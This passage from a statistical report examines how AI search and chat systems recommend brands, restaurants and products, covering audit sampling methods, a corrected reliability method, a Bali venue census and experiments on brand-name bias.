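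Time seems to matter less over a few weeks. Schulte and colleagues put the same Swiss German questions to four AI search engines over about 45 days, and separately up to ten times within 24 hours. The brands named on consecutive days had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.59, depending on the product category. The overlap within 24 hours was only 0.33 to 0.48, though it should have been higher than the overlap between days if daily changes mattered much. The two collections also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

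Over a longer period, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, also by Żatuchin, compared brands' recommendation shares in February and September 2026 and found a rank correlation of 0.994. Both rounds requested the same model versions, so the result doesn't show that shares stay stable when a provider releases a new model. Extra runs may not help if the answers shift during an audit, since *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that sampling over a longer window doesn't necessarily make an estimate more reliable when the model's behaviour changes within it.

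### Resampling whole prompts

Auditors often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data they already have. The estimate depends on what they draw.

Suppose an auditor runs ten prompts ten times each, and a brand appears in every answer to five of the prompts and in no answer to the other five. Its overall rate is 50%. If the auditor draws 100 answers at random from the set, putting each back before the next draw, and repeats this a thousand times, 95% of the resulting rates fall between about 40% and 60%. If the auditor instead draws ten whole prompts the same way, keeping all ten answers to each, the range is about 20% to 80%.

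The wider range is the fairer one for a claim about the market. A different auditor would have written ten different prompts, and the brand might have suited three of them or seven. Drawing single answers hides this, because every imitation study then contains close to the same mix of prompts. (If all ten prompts gave similar rates, the two methods would nearly agree, so resampling prompts costs little when wording doesn't matter.)

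*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) studied language models that answer surveys in place of people. Its panels had 500 simulated respondents but only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and resampling prompts made the intervals a median of 2.27 times wider. All 20 wider intervals still excluded zero, so they didn't overturn any conclusion.

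In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes*, Jack and colleagues accept that the prompt is the right unit of analysis, but they don't use it for their headline results. For example, they report that GPT-5.4 mini recommended 29.4% of the category leaders that came up in its searches or answers, with an interval of 28.9% to 29.9%. They acknowledge that this interval is too narrow because it treats every pairing of a run and a brand as independent. In a follow-up, they resampled 50 prompts. Category leaders appeared 0.7 points more often with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4 mini, with an interval of −0.5 to +1.9, so at least 750 runs of each model weren't enough to show a difference.

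The same logic applies within a single answer. *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026) measures how often AI search engines cite particular websites. When resampling, it keeps all the citations from one query together because the engine produced them together. Sielinski, who works for the AI visibility company IQRush, also tested how many answers it takes for the ranking of websites to settle. Across 30 combinations of topic and search engine, the number needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 ranged from 40 to more than the study collected.

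### The Dice Roll Method

Żatuchin's Dice Roll Method is an attempt to standardize repeated questioning. The auditor fixes the settings, records the model version and date of every call, and uses at least two models from different providers. The auditor runs each prompt ten times in a pilot to determine how many runs the full audit needs, and compares earlier and later answers to check whether the model changed during the audit.

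The calculation uses the generalizability coefficient, G, which comes from educational testing. There it describes how far differences in pupils' scores reflect the pupils and not the luck of a particular test. Here the thing under test is a cell, meaning one question put to one model, and G is the share of the variance between cell averages that comes from real differences between the cells:

G = σ²_cell / (σ²_cell + σ²_residual / n)

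The cell variance measures how much the true averages differ. The residual variance measures how much answers vary within a cell, and averaging over n runs divides it by n. G is near 1 when luck hardly affects the averages and near 0 when luck explains almost all the differences between them.

Setting G to 0.80, a common threshold, and solving for n gives the pilot rule:

n = 4 × σ²_residual / σ²_cell

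For G = 0.90, the 4 becomes a 9. If every cell has the same number of runs, n, the variances are easy to estimate. The residual variance is the average of the variances within the cells. The cell variance is the variance of the cell averages minus 1/n of the residual variance.

Żatuchin applied this to the 250 questions from *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, which were each put to three models, five times per model. The cell variance was 0.414 and the residual variance 0.080, so G at five runs is 0.414 / (0.414 + 0.080/5), or 0.96. The pilot rule gives 0.77 runs, so a single run is enough for a G of 0.80.

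In the other test, Gemini answered five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts ten times each. The versions differed in who the gift was for. The residual variance was 0.082, almost the same as before, but the cell variance was only 0.006. G at five runs was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The rule gives 56 runs, but its interval starts at 19 and has no upper limit, because the five versions didn't differ at all in 35% of the bootstrap samples.

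Gemini's answers were about equally noisy in both studies. G differs because the 250 questions ranged from payment processors to consulting firms and so had very different answers, while the five gift questions had similar ones. G therefore describes a particular set of comparisons, and an auditor can raise it by including more varied questions. Naming brands in the questions may also raise G, and 55 of the 250 questions named them.

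More fundamentally, both figures measure how many brands an answer names (on a logarithmic scale), not which ones. A model that always named three brands, but a different three each time, would have no residual variance. So 0.96 is no evidence that five runs can establish whether a particular brand is excluded.

### The withdrawn run counts

The first version of *The Dice Roll Method*, from September 2026, recommended fixed numbers of runs: 5 to 7 for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. It based these on G values of 0.58 at five runs, 0.74 at ten and 0.81 at fifteen.

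Those values came from synthetic data, not chatbots. The analysis notebook loaded the real study files before a later step replaced them with generated data. The formula was right, but its inputs, a cell variance of 0.202 and a residual variance of 0.724, were artificial. The same replacement affected the paper's comparisons of gifts for men and women. A separate test for changes over time used the real files, but it read a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of the brands. Two of the power figures, 0.44 and 0.23 at five runs, matched no code in the project.

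In October, Żatuchin recomputed the results, withdrew the fixed run counts and added a full correction notice on the paper's second page. On the real data, the counts were far higher than necessary for the 250 questions and too low for the gift questions, where even 20 runs don't give the precision originally claimed.

The pilot rule has better support. Żatuchin tested it on three collections of repeated answers from other research groups, covering political questions and standard AI benchmarks, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. In 37 of 39 cases, variances estimated from ten runs predicted the reliability of an average over a given number of runs to within 0.05. The other two were partial successes. Only ten of the 39 cases, all from one collection about political questions, tested series longer than the pilot (20 and 50 runs). At five runs, one model had a G of only 0.07 while others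 exceeded 0.99, which is another reason to distrust any fixed number of runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separately recommends a small pilot to find where the variance lies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, also supports splitting up variance in AI evaluations.

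However, none of those outside collections concerns brands. Żatuchin collected all the brand data and runs Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the method. The public code repository still holds the old notebook, and the corrected code is available only on request. Malthouse and colleagues have posted the data from their 40-run experiment, which might allow an independent test.

### Reliable averages and weak comparisons

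An auditor testing whether a model names fewer brands for one kind of customer than for another needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Żatuchin simulated the simplest case, in which one model answers one prompt under two conditions. The effect size was Cliff's delta, the chance that a random answer from one condition names more brands than a random answer from the other, minus the chance that it names fewer. A delta of 0.474 counts as large. With five runs per condition, a Mann-Whitney test had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large effect (its power). With ten runs, the chance was 43% to 63%. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs per condition for a large effect and at least 30 for a medium one.

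With three runs per condition, this permutation test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, so even if every answer in one group names more brands than every answer in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Power can be this low while G is 0.96 because two cells picked at random usually differ far more than two versions of one prompt do. Based on the variances from the 250 questions, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. Two random cells typically differ by about 0.91, or five standard errors, which is easy to detect. Even a large effect between two versions of one prompt is only about 0.25, or 1.4 standard errors, which is less than the roughly two that a test needs.

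Pooling prompts greatly increases statistical power. When Żatuchin simulated eight prompts and three models together, five runs of each gave 97% power even for a medium effect. That figure is an upper limit based on assumed numbers, but it again suggests that adding prompts is better than repeating one.

Comparisons for a single brand are just as weak. If a brand appears in three of five answers for one group and one of five for another, Fisher's exact test, the usual check for counts this small, gives a p-value of 0.52. The p-value falls below 0.05 only with a split as wide as four against none.

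Cost is rarely a good reason to stop at five runs. At Żatuchin's estimate of half a cent per API call, ten runs of 250 questions on three models cost $37.50. To show that a brand is excluded, though, trying new wordings is usually more useful than repeating the same prompt. A brand absent from 300 runs of one prompt probably appears in fewer than 1% of answers to that prompt. If it is also absent when 300 prompts, drawn at random from the wordings shoppers use, are run once each, the same limit applies to its average rate across all such wordings.

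## What share of a real market is never recommended?

For the Bali census, Pitenin counted the cafés, restaurants and bars of greater Canggu and greater Ubud and asked four AI systems 96 questions. In 2,208 answers, the systems never recommended 4,087 of the 4,776 venues, or 85.6%. Some of those venues may barely be in business, but among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, the share never recommended was still 72.6%.

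### Counting every restaurant

Pitenin drew a boundary around each area and collected the venues inside it from Google Places, Google's directory of businesses. The directory returns at most 20 places per request, so a single request for central Ubud would miss nearly all of its venues. Pitenin's software therefore divided the map into cells and requested the restaurants, cafés, bars, coffee shops and bakeries in each. If a request returned exactly 20 places, the cell probably contained more, so the software split it into four cells with half the radius and searched those, down to a radius of 130 metres. The search took 760 requests.

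Pitenin then looked up about 220 names that the AI systems had recommended but the census seemed to lack. Most were already in it. This check added 70 venues to the final census, such as hotel restaurants and coworking cafés that Google lists under other business types. Adding them hardly changed the result, since the share of venues never recommended would be about 87% without them.

The questions covered eight kinds of customer: a remote worker, a couple on a date, someone hosting a business meeting, a backpacker, a family, someone with a dietary restriction such as veganism, a coffee enthusiast and a group out late. There were six differently worded questions per customer type in each area. Pitenin sent them through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity over seven days, with search on. Perplexity answered every question ten times, the OpenAI and Google models five times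 and Claude three times, because of the cost. Claude was limited to two searches per answer and nearly always used both.

Software matched 87.9% of the venue names in the answers to venues in the census. The rest included closed venues, places outside the two areas and many names that Pitenin couldn't verify, so a few "invisible" venues may have appeared under names that the software failed to recognise. Even in the implausible case that each of the 1,511 unmatched mentions recommended a different invisible venue, the share never recommended would still be 54%.

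### How surprising is 85.6%?

The systems made 9,791 recommendations, about two for every venue in the census. A rough comparison, which does not come from Pitenin's paper, is to hand out the same number at random, with every venue equally likely each time. The share of venues that would get none is

(1 − 1/4,776)^9,791 ≈ e^(−9,791/4,776) ≈ 0.13

So pure chance would miss about 13% of the market, and the systems missed 85.6%.

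This model is too simple. It ignores what people asked for, and a beach club is a poor answer for somebody who needs a quiet table for video calls. It also treats every recommendation as a fresh draw, although each question was asked 23 times. If each system instead had one random list per question and repeated it on every rerun, there would be 384 different lists with 4.4 names each, or about 1,700 separate draws. These would miss 70% of venues even though no venue was favoured. Real answers change partly from run to run, so a fairer benchmark lies between 13% and 70%, and the observed rate is above 70%.

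Even an excellent recommender would leave most venues out. A guide that named the ten best places for each of eight kinds of customer in two areas would cover at most 160 venues and never mention the other 97%, yet every diner could still eat well. A high invisibility rate therefore hurts restaurant owners more than diners, because most owners can expect no customers from these questions.

Lo objects to the denominator for a similar reason. In housing, the comparison should be with the listings a particular renter could take, not with all listings. The equivalent in Bali would be a separate rate for each customer. For someone with a dairy allergy, it would be the share of restaurants safe for them that were never named in answers to their questions. Calculating it would take information about menus and kitchens that the census doesn't have.

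### Is the rate really a minimum?

Pitenin calls 85.6% a floor, because adding the venues that the census missed would almost surely push the rate up. To estimate how many are missing, Pitenin used a method that biologists use to count fish. They tag some, put them back and see what share of a second catch has tags. Here the second catch was Foursquare's open list of places. After Pitenin dropped duplicates and entries that nobody had refreshed since before 2024, it held 3,516 places to eat and drink, and about 1,789 of them were in the census. If the census has 51% of Foursquare's places, it presumably has about 51% of all places:

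N ≈ (4,776 + 1) × (3,516 + 1) / (1,789 + 1) − 1 ≈ 9,400

If the market has 9,400 restaurants, at least 92.6% of them are never recommended. But 9,400 is probably too high, because the places listed only on Foursquare were mostly tiny food stalls, hotel counters and others that few people would call restaurants, and some had probably closed.

Pitenin is right about venues missing from the census, but the argument covers only the denominator. The number of venues recommended depends on the questions, and 96 questions can't represent everything people ask about food. None of them asks for Japanese, Italian or Mexican food, or for somewhere within walking distance of a particular street. A sushi bar could be recommended only as a good place for something like a date or a late dinner. All the questions were also in English. Asking more kinds of questions could lead to more venues being recommended.

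There is some evidence that further runs would have kept adding new venues. Two weeks later, Pitenin put 16 of the questions to the systems again. Of the 359 venues named in answer to those questions in either period, only 47% came up in both, so many venues evidently appear only rarely. If the market is bigger than the census, at least 85.6% of it was missing from these answers, but the share never recommended to diners in general could be lower.

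### Restaurants in America and Christmas markets in Germany

Rates are even higher in other places. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 invented users in each neighbourhood. On average, a model never mentioned 94.2% of the venues there.

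That figure is for one model at a time, whereas Pitenin counts a venue as visible if any of the four systems recommended it even once. This difference alone should make the American rate higher. The 320 users also differed in age, income, sex and where they lived, but not in what they felt like eating, so the requests covered a narrow range no matter how many times the researchers sent them.

Newer models left out slightly less of the market. The share never recommended fell from 97.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 91.1% for GPT-6 Luna, and Google's newer model improved by a similar amount. Letting GPT-6 Luna search the web didn't lower the share, and raised it in three of the five cities.

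Chen and colleagues then gave each model a list of 100 real venues in the neighbourhood and told it to pick ten, again once for each user. Random picks would almost certainly have covered the whole list in 320 rounds, but the average model never picked 41.5% of the venues. Nearly a fifth got no picks from any of the five models. Every venue was in the prompt, so missing information explains only part of the omissions.

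German Christmas markets give the most extreme ratio. Spennemann (2026), in *Examining the usefulness of generative AI as a travel recommender system*, questioned ChatGPT about them over five days in February. According to Pitenin's summary, ChatGPT kept returning to about five famous markets out of some 2,000. TravelPulse's *Five Traditional Christmas Markets to Visit in Germany in 2026* gives a total of about 3,250 for winter 2024. If ChatGPT named only five, the invisibility rate is 99.75% with the first total and 99.85% with the second. Neither rate is very informative, because any short list covers only a small fraction of a market that size. The repetition is more interesting, because a system drawing at random from 2,000 markets would almost never name the same five twice.

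### What gets a restaurant into the answer

Pitenin also compared recommended venues with unrecommended ones. The analysis covers 1,275 venues, each of which could have appeared in 1,104 answers (48 questions about its area, 23 runs each). On average, a venue appeared in 0.65% of those answers.

The results are odds ratios. If p is the probability of appearing, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model estimates how each feature multiplies them when the other features, the system and the kind of customer stay the same:

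log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, with an odds ratio of e^b for each feature

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The odds ratio for having a website is 1.92, so a venue that would appear in 0.65% of answers without a website would appear in about 1.24% with one.

A separate analysis covers only answers that named at least two venues in the census, and estimates which venue features are associated with being named first. It gives each venue i a score s_i based on its features, and models the probability that venue i comes first as e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all the venues in that answer.

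| Feature | Entering an answer | Coming first in it |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 (1.40–2.62) | 1.33 (1.07–1.66) |
| Number of Google reviews, per SD | 1.64 (1.37–1.97) | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) |
| Price information listed | 1.54 (1.13–2.10) | 1.32 (1.14–1.53) |
| Mentions on the web, per SD | 1.44 (1.12–1.85) | 0.92 (0.81–1.05) |
| Star rating, per SD | 0.89 (0.76–1.03) | 1.17 (1.08–1.28) |
| Number of review sites and blogs covering it, per SD | 0.90 (0.80–1.02) | 1.23 (1.13–1.33) |

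(The brackets hold 95% intervals. "Per SD" means for a rise of one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale for reviews and web mentions.)

Star rating has no detectable association with whether a venue appears in an answer, but it is associated with whether the venue is listed first. Pitenin attributes this to the system working in two steps. It first has to find a venue in the pages its search returns, and a place with a website, hundreds of reviews and several blog posts is easier to find. The model then compares the venues it has found, and a rating can count only at this step.

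The citations fit this account. The systems cited 986 different websites, and the one they cited most was that of a single venue, Finns Beach Club, with 5.3% of citations compared with 2.3% for TripAdvisor. Chen and colleagues' data also fit, since neighbourhoods with fewer Yelp reviews and fewer real visits had slightly higher invisibility rates.

A large gap in review counts can affect a venue's odds of entry more than having a website does. A venue two standard deviations above another in reviews has odds 2.7 times as high (1.64²). Pitenin calls the website effect the largest at entry, but the comparison isn't fair because a venue either has a website or doesn't, while review counts vary widely.

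None of this proves that building a website would help, because well-run restaurants tend to have websites and to attract attention for other reasons. A Foursquare listing, which Pitenin had expected to matter, made no difference at entry once the software matched names properly. Pitenin works for Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses and so stands to benefit from advice to collect more reviews. In the study's favour, Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

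The result for star rating needs the most care because it bears on whether diners are missing restaurants as good as the visible ones. Pitenin argues that the invisible majority isn't a "quality filter", but the analysis compares venues with equal numbers of reviews. A good restaurant attracts more diners, who write more reviews, so quality may still help a venue get into answers through its review count.

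The choice of venues could also hide an effect. Pitenin analysed every venue the systems mentioned, plus 620 others drawn from groups with different ratings and review counts. If this sampling made the ratings of the two sets more alike than they are in the market, it would pull the odds ratio towards 1. Comparing the average ratings of visible and invisible venues across the whole census would be a useful check.

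### Why rating matters so much for hotels

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) found in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* that rating had the strongest influence on the models' choices, which seems to contradict the restaurant result. They showed twelve models five invented hotels at a time and asked each model to recommend one. They randomised each hotel's rating, price, number of reviews, other features and position in the list. Each model made 3,024 choices across three kinds of traveller and nine wordings of the request.

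Because the features are random, hotels with high ratings are no cheaper or more popular than the rest. If models pick them more often, the rating itself must be the reason. The Bali audit can't establish this kind of causal link.

| Change to the hotel | Effect on its chance of being the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 points |
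| $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 points |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points (no detectable effect) |

With five hotels to choose from, the average chance of being chosen is 20%. The effects of rating therefore imply that models chose a hotel rated 3.9 about 6% of the time and one rated 4.7 about 38%. Baig and colleagues also express the effects in money. An extra $120 in price lowers a hotel's chance by 30 percentage points, or a quarter of a point per dollar, so the better rating is worth about $126 a night. Being first in the list is worth about $12, although list position gives no information about the hotel. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

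The models' explanations left out some of this. They almost never mentioned list position as a reason, and rarely the number of reviews.

The two studies can both be right, because the experiment always included the hotels and their ratings in the prompt. A restaurant rated 4.9 doesn't benefit from its rating if none of the pages the system retrieves mention the restaurant.

Still, the match is looser than Pitenin suggests. Among five otherwise equal restaurants, the odds ratio of 1.17 for rating raises the chance of coming first from 20% to about 23%, far less than the hotel effect. Pitenin calls rating the strongest signal for order, but the number of reviews has a higher odds ratio, 1.30. The gap between the restaurant and hotel effects could arise because a blog's list of cafés may not give ratings, and the restaurants that make it into an answer may have similar ones. The hotels' ratings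 were always shown and differed by up to 0.8 stars. Neither study followed the same venues from search to final choice, so the two-step account remains a good hypothesis.

If it is correct, restaurants that want to be found should worry first about appearing in the answer at all, especially because position in the answer made little difference in Iannelli and Ai's data.

### A few favourites or a long tail?

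None of the 689 venues that got at least one recommendation dominated. The most recommended, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, got 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together got 28.5%. Pitenin concludes that it is hard for a venue to get recommended at all, but that competition among those that do is fairly open.

The 1.9% understates Seniman's position. It amounts to about 186 recommendations, which could reasonably come only from the 1,104 runs about Ubud. Seniman would therefore have appeared in roughly one in six answers about Ubud, even counting answers to questions about business lunches and late-night drinks.

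Pitenin also reports a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n² × mean of x)

Here x_i is the number of recommendations venue i received and n is the number of venues. For the 689 recommended venues, G is 0.67, which describes competition among restaurants that the systems already recommend. Adding the 4,087 venues with zero recommendations raises G for the market to 1 − (689/4,776) × (1 − 0.67), or 0.95.

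The same problem affects comparisons with brands. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* covers 50 brands, ten in each of five industries, and its revised version gives an average Gini of 0.30, far lower than Bali's. Żatuchin picked the brands by hand, mostly market leaders and some regional challengers, so the sample has almost no long tail. With only ten brands per industry, the coefficient also can't exceed 0.90.

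A hand-picked list can also miss the leading brands. For 19 of the 250 questions, none of the ten sampled brands appeared in even half of the answers. In 18 of those cases, the most frequently named brand was outside the sample, so an auditor who looked only at the sample would have concluded that no brand stood out. For example, Instacart appeared in every answer about quick grocery delivery, and the telehealth service Doxy.me appeared in every answer about offering remote appointments.

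### Do the systems leave out the same places?

Asking a second chatbot helps somewhat. Pitenin compared the 20 venues that each of four systems recommended most often. Perplexity and OpenAI overlapped least, with ten shared venues (a Jaccard overlap of 0.33), and OpenAI and Claude overlapped most, with 14 (0.54). Eight venues appeared on all four lists, and 15 appeared on only one. Some of this disagreement is noise, since repeated answers from the same system had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.22 (Claude) to 0.45 (Gemini).

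For brands, Żatuchin compared the single brand that each system named most often for each question, which is easier to agree on. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity all had the same top brand for 57.2% of the 250 questions in February and 60.8% in September. They would have agreed about 6% of the time if each had named its usual top brands regardless of the question. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did not use search, agreed with each other on 74% of questions, and each agreed with Perplexity, which always searches, on about 64%.

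Pitenin and others cite older figures from this study, a Gini of 0.28 and agreement of 41.6%, which Żatuchin has since corrected. The original software matched brand names even inside other words, so it counted "they" and "key" as mentions of the consulting firm EY. After the correction, the number of answers counted as naming EY fell from 2,912 to 437.

The instability in Bali doesn't seem to come from time passing. When Pitenin repeated the 16 questions after two weeks, the new answers overlapped with the old ones about as much as reruns within the original week overlapped with each other. For OpenAI, the overlap was 0.31 across the two weeks and 0.29 within the original week. For Perplexity, it was 0.34 and 0.40. Gemini's overlap was higher across the two weeks, at 0.59 against 0.45, but that comparison drew on more runs. A restaurant's chance of appearing therefore seems fairly steady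 over two weeks, even though any single answer is unpredictable.

### Closed restaurants and invented ones

The systems recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times. Reviews and blog posts, which are correlated with appearing in an answer, stay online after a restaurant closes. An auditor without a census would probably have counted most of these recommendations as successful.

Invented restaurants were rarer. Pitenin found one name that was probably made up, which accounted for ten mentions, or 0.08% of the total. This is a minimum, because Pitenin counted a name as invented only on strong evidence and classed many others as unverifiable. Chen and colleagues counted every name they couldn't match to a real local venue, and got 31.1%. The closest figure for Bali is the 12.1% of mentions that stayed unmatched. Most of the American answers also came from models with search off,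 though turning it on significantly reduced the rate of unmatched names in only two of the five cities.

Bali's tourist areas may be an easy case because travel blogs cover them so thoroughly. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim, 2026) checked recommendations for local services in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas against official registries. In fields with little web coverage, most of the names models gave without search were invented. With search on, 64% to 71% of the recommendations matched a real provider.

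## Do models favour a known name when the products are equal?

A famous brand may appear in more answers because its products are better, because more websites mention it, or because models favour the name itself. Ordinary answers can't separate these explanations. A name-swap experiment isolates the last one by changing only the brand name in a product description and checking whether the model treats the product better or worse.

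A product description can reveal the maker through a product name, a trademarked ingredient or a web address as well as the brand name, so the experimenter replaces all of these with placeholders and then fills them with real or invented names. To isolate the effect of the name, the experimenter also has to vary the order of the products, because models favour some positions, and rerun each prompt with the same names to measure how much the answers differ anyway. A name effect has to be larger than that variation.

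Such experiments can test for two biases. Familiarity bias is a preference for names the model knows over names it doesn't when the descriptions are the same. Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend well-known brands more often than lesser-known ones. A model that favoured all the names it recognised equally over unknown ones would have a familiarity bias but no popularity bias.

### One real moisturiser and nine invented ones

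In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, star rating and number of reviews. Nine had invented names, such as Dermaluxe Hydrate. The tenth was real: CeraVe for moisturiser and cleanser, Paula's Choice for exfoliant and EltaMD for sunscreen. The prompt described a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked for one recommendation. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

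The 670 trials cover only three real brands. When Chu and Hou asked the models in English for the top five brands of each type of product, the brand used in the trials appeared in every list. In Chinese, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the top-five lists but still won every trial. A brand evidently doesn't need to be one of the first a model would name, as long as it is the only option the model recognises. Anker cables and Duracell batteries also won every valid trial against invented rivals.

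The real brand's advantage shrank quickly once the products differed. When the product details were identical, the invented brand won only 4% to 6% of the time. After Chu and Hou gave it a small advantage, amounting to a tenth of a star, a 10% discount or twice as many reviews, it won 64%, 67% and 80% of the time. When the invented brand was clearly better, the models chose the real one in only 3% of trials.

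Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand breaks even with a known one when it has a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They drew a straight line between the results for identical products and those for the smallest advantage, and tested nothing in between. The figures are also averages across models that behaved very differently. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Its success rate with Claude levelled off at 42.5%, so it did not break even with that model at any rating advantage they tested.

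They also report that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rank, compared with 82.4% for price, rating and reviews. Those shares depend on how much the products differ. The experiment included products of high, medium and low quality, and the low-quality ones ranked near the bottom regardless of brand. Among medium-quality products, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten, compared with 5.6 for invented ones. That is a large effect, and shoppers often choose among products of roughly similar quality.

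Unproven claims also helped the invented brand. Chu and Hou added a sentence to its description saying that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people had shown it worked. No such trial existed, but the brand now won 73% of two-way choices, about as many as it would have won with an extra 0.17 stars. Claims of happy customers raised its success rate to 51%, while warnings about limited stock raised it to only 12%. A more extravagant version that cited a Stanford laboratory and an industry award won 93% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 9% with Claude.

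In lists of ten products, a single invented brand citing the false trial cut the real brand's share from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made the same claim, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand gains by exaggerating but almost all the gain disappears once every brand does it. They also warn that brands that make no claims become invisible, because they got none of the 1,414 recommendations in tests where some rivals made claims. But those brands also got no recommendations when no brand made claims, so this isn't evidence of an extra penalty for making none.

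### The same page under different names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran a more realistic test. They gave four models 24 Italian shopping questions, each with five real product pages to rank. Four of the pages stayed the same, while the fifth appeared under several brand names with otherwise identical text. For running shoes, for example, the fifth was an Asics page, and other versions replaced the Asics name with Nike, Mizuno or an invented brand called Kervino.

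The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the page in three ways, to make it better organised, smoother or more authoritative, without adding or removing facts. Each page appeared equally often in every position. The main experiment produced 38,400 rankings from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2, all with search turned off.

| Comparison | Places gained out of five | 95% interval |
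|---|---|---|
| True brand and product name, against invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand, against invented brand (both with an invented product name) | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less popular real brand, against invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| More popular real brand, against less popular real brand | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rewritten text, against original text | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

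The page ranked 3.21 on average under its true name and 3.65 under an invented one. The true name improved the rank with every model, from 0.24 places with DeepSeek to 0.57 with GPT-5.5. The improvement was 0.68 places in fashion and beauty but only about a quarter of a place in sport and travel.

These results are good evidence of familiarity bias. They show no clear popularity bias at equal content. Nike's name, for example, did not clearly help more than Mizuno's, as it should have if models favoured more popular brands. But the interval for that comparison extends to 0.22, so a moderate effect is still possible.

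A model could recognise the maker from the text alone. When Monaco and colleagues removed all the names and asked whose page it was, the models answered correctly 38% of the time. But the true name helped recognisable pages about as much as others, so such recognition probably doesn't explain the result.

Monaco and colleagues changed only the style of the descriptions, whereas Chu and Hou's successful descriptions added new but false evidence. This difference may explain why the rewriting result seems to contradict Chu and Hou's finding that marketing language works. Together, the two experiments suggest that models respond much more to what a description claims than to how well it is written.

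### Why one study finds total dominance and the other half a place

A small preference can decide every choice between otherwise identical products. Suppose a model in effect scores each product out of ten and adds one point for a familiar name. If ten products are identical except that one has a familiar name, the model will pick that one every time. It would do the same if the name added only a hundredth of a point, as long as random variation in the scores was smaller than that.

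Suppose the model ranks five different pages, and the scores of the four rivals are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The extra point moves a page past a rival only if the rival's score falls within that one-point gap, which has a one in ten chance. On average, the page passes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 rivals. The same preference can therefore make a page win every time in the first experiment but move it up less than half a place on average in the second.

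A forced choice between identical products can therefore detect even a slight preference, but it is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. Chu and Hou's trials with better rivals are more informative about strength. The other differences between the two studies probably matter too. Chu and Hou tested a real brand against only invented rivals, while Monaco and colleagues tested a page against four real brands and used newer models to do the ranking.

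Losing half a place can still cause an omission, because a page that slips from third to fourth drops out of an answer that recommends only three products. Both experiments also help the unknown brand by placing its description in the prompt, so it doesn't have to turn up in a search first.

### When a known name hurts

A test with one real brand among nine invented ones cannot show whether models favour the known name or penalise the unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue that models favour the known name, because a small advantage was enough to overcome the effect and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. Neither reason is convincing, since a mild penalty for unknown names would be just as easy to overcome, and cables and batteries may differ in other ways. Monaco and colleagues' results fit a penalty at least as well as a preference for known names, because even a less popular real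 brand beat an invented one and extra popularity made no detectable difference.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, wrote profiles of real internet providers and business software, then compared a model's top three out of five with the brand names shown and with them hidden. For GPT-5.4 nano, showing the names changed how often each product made the top three 2.1 times as much as an unchanged rerun did, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the ratio was 3.3.

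The best-known brands didn't always benefit from being named. With GPT-5.4 nano, the large American provider Spectrum fell by 33 percentage points once its name appeared, while Google Fiber gained 12. Loopio, a niche software vendor, gained 16. Spectrum is a cable company and the questions were about fibre internet, so the model may have inferred relevant information from its name that the profile left out.

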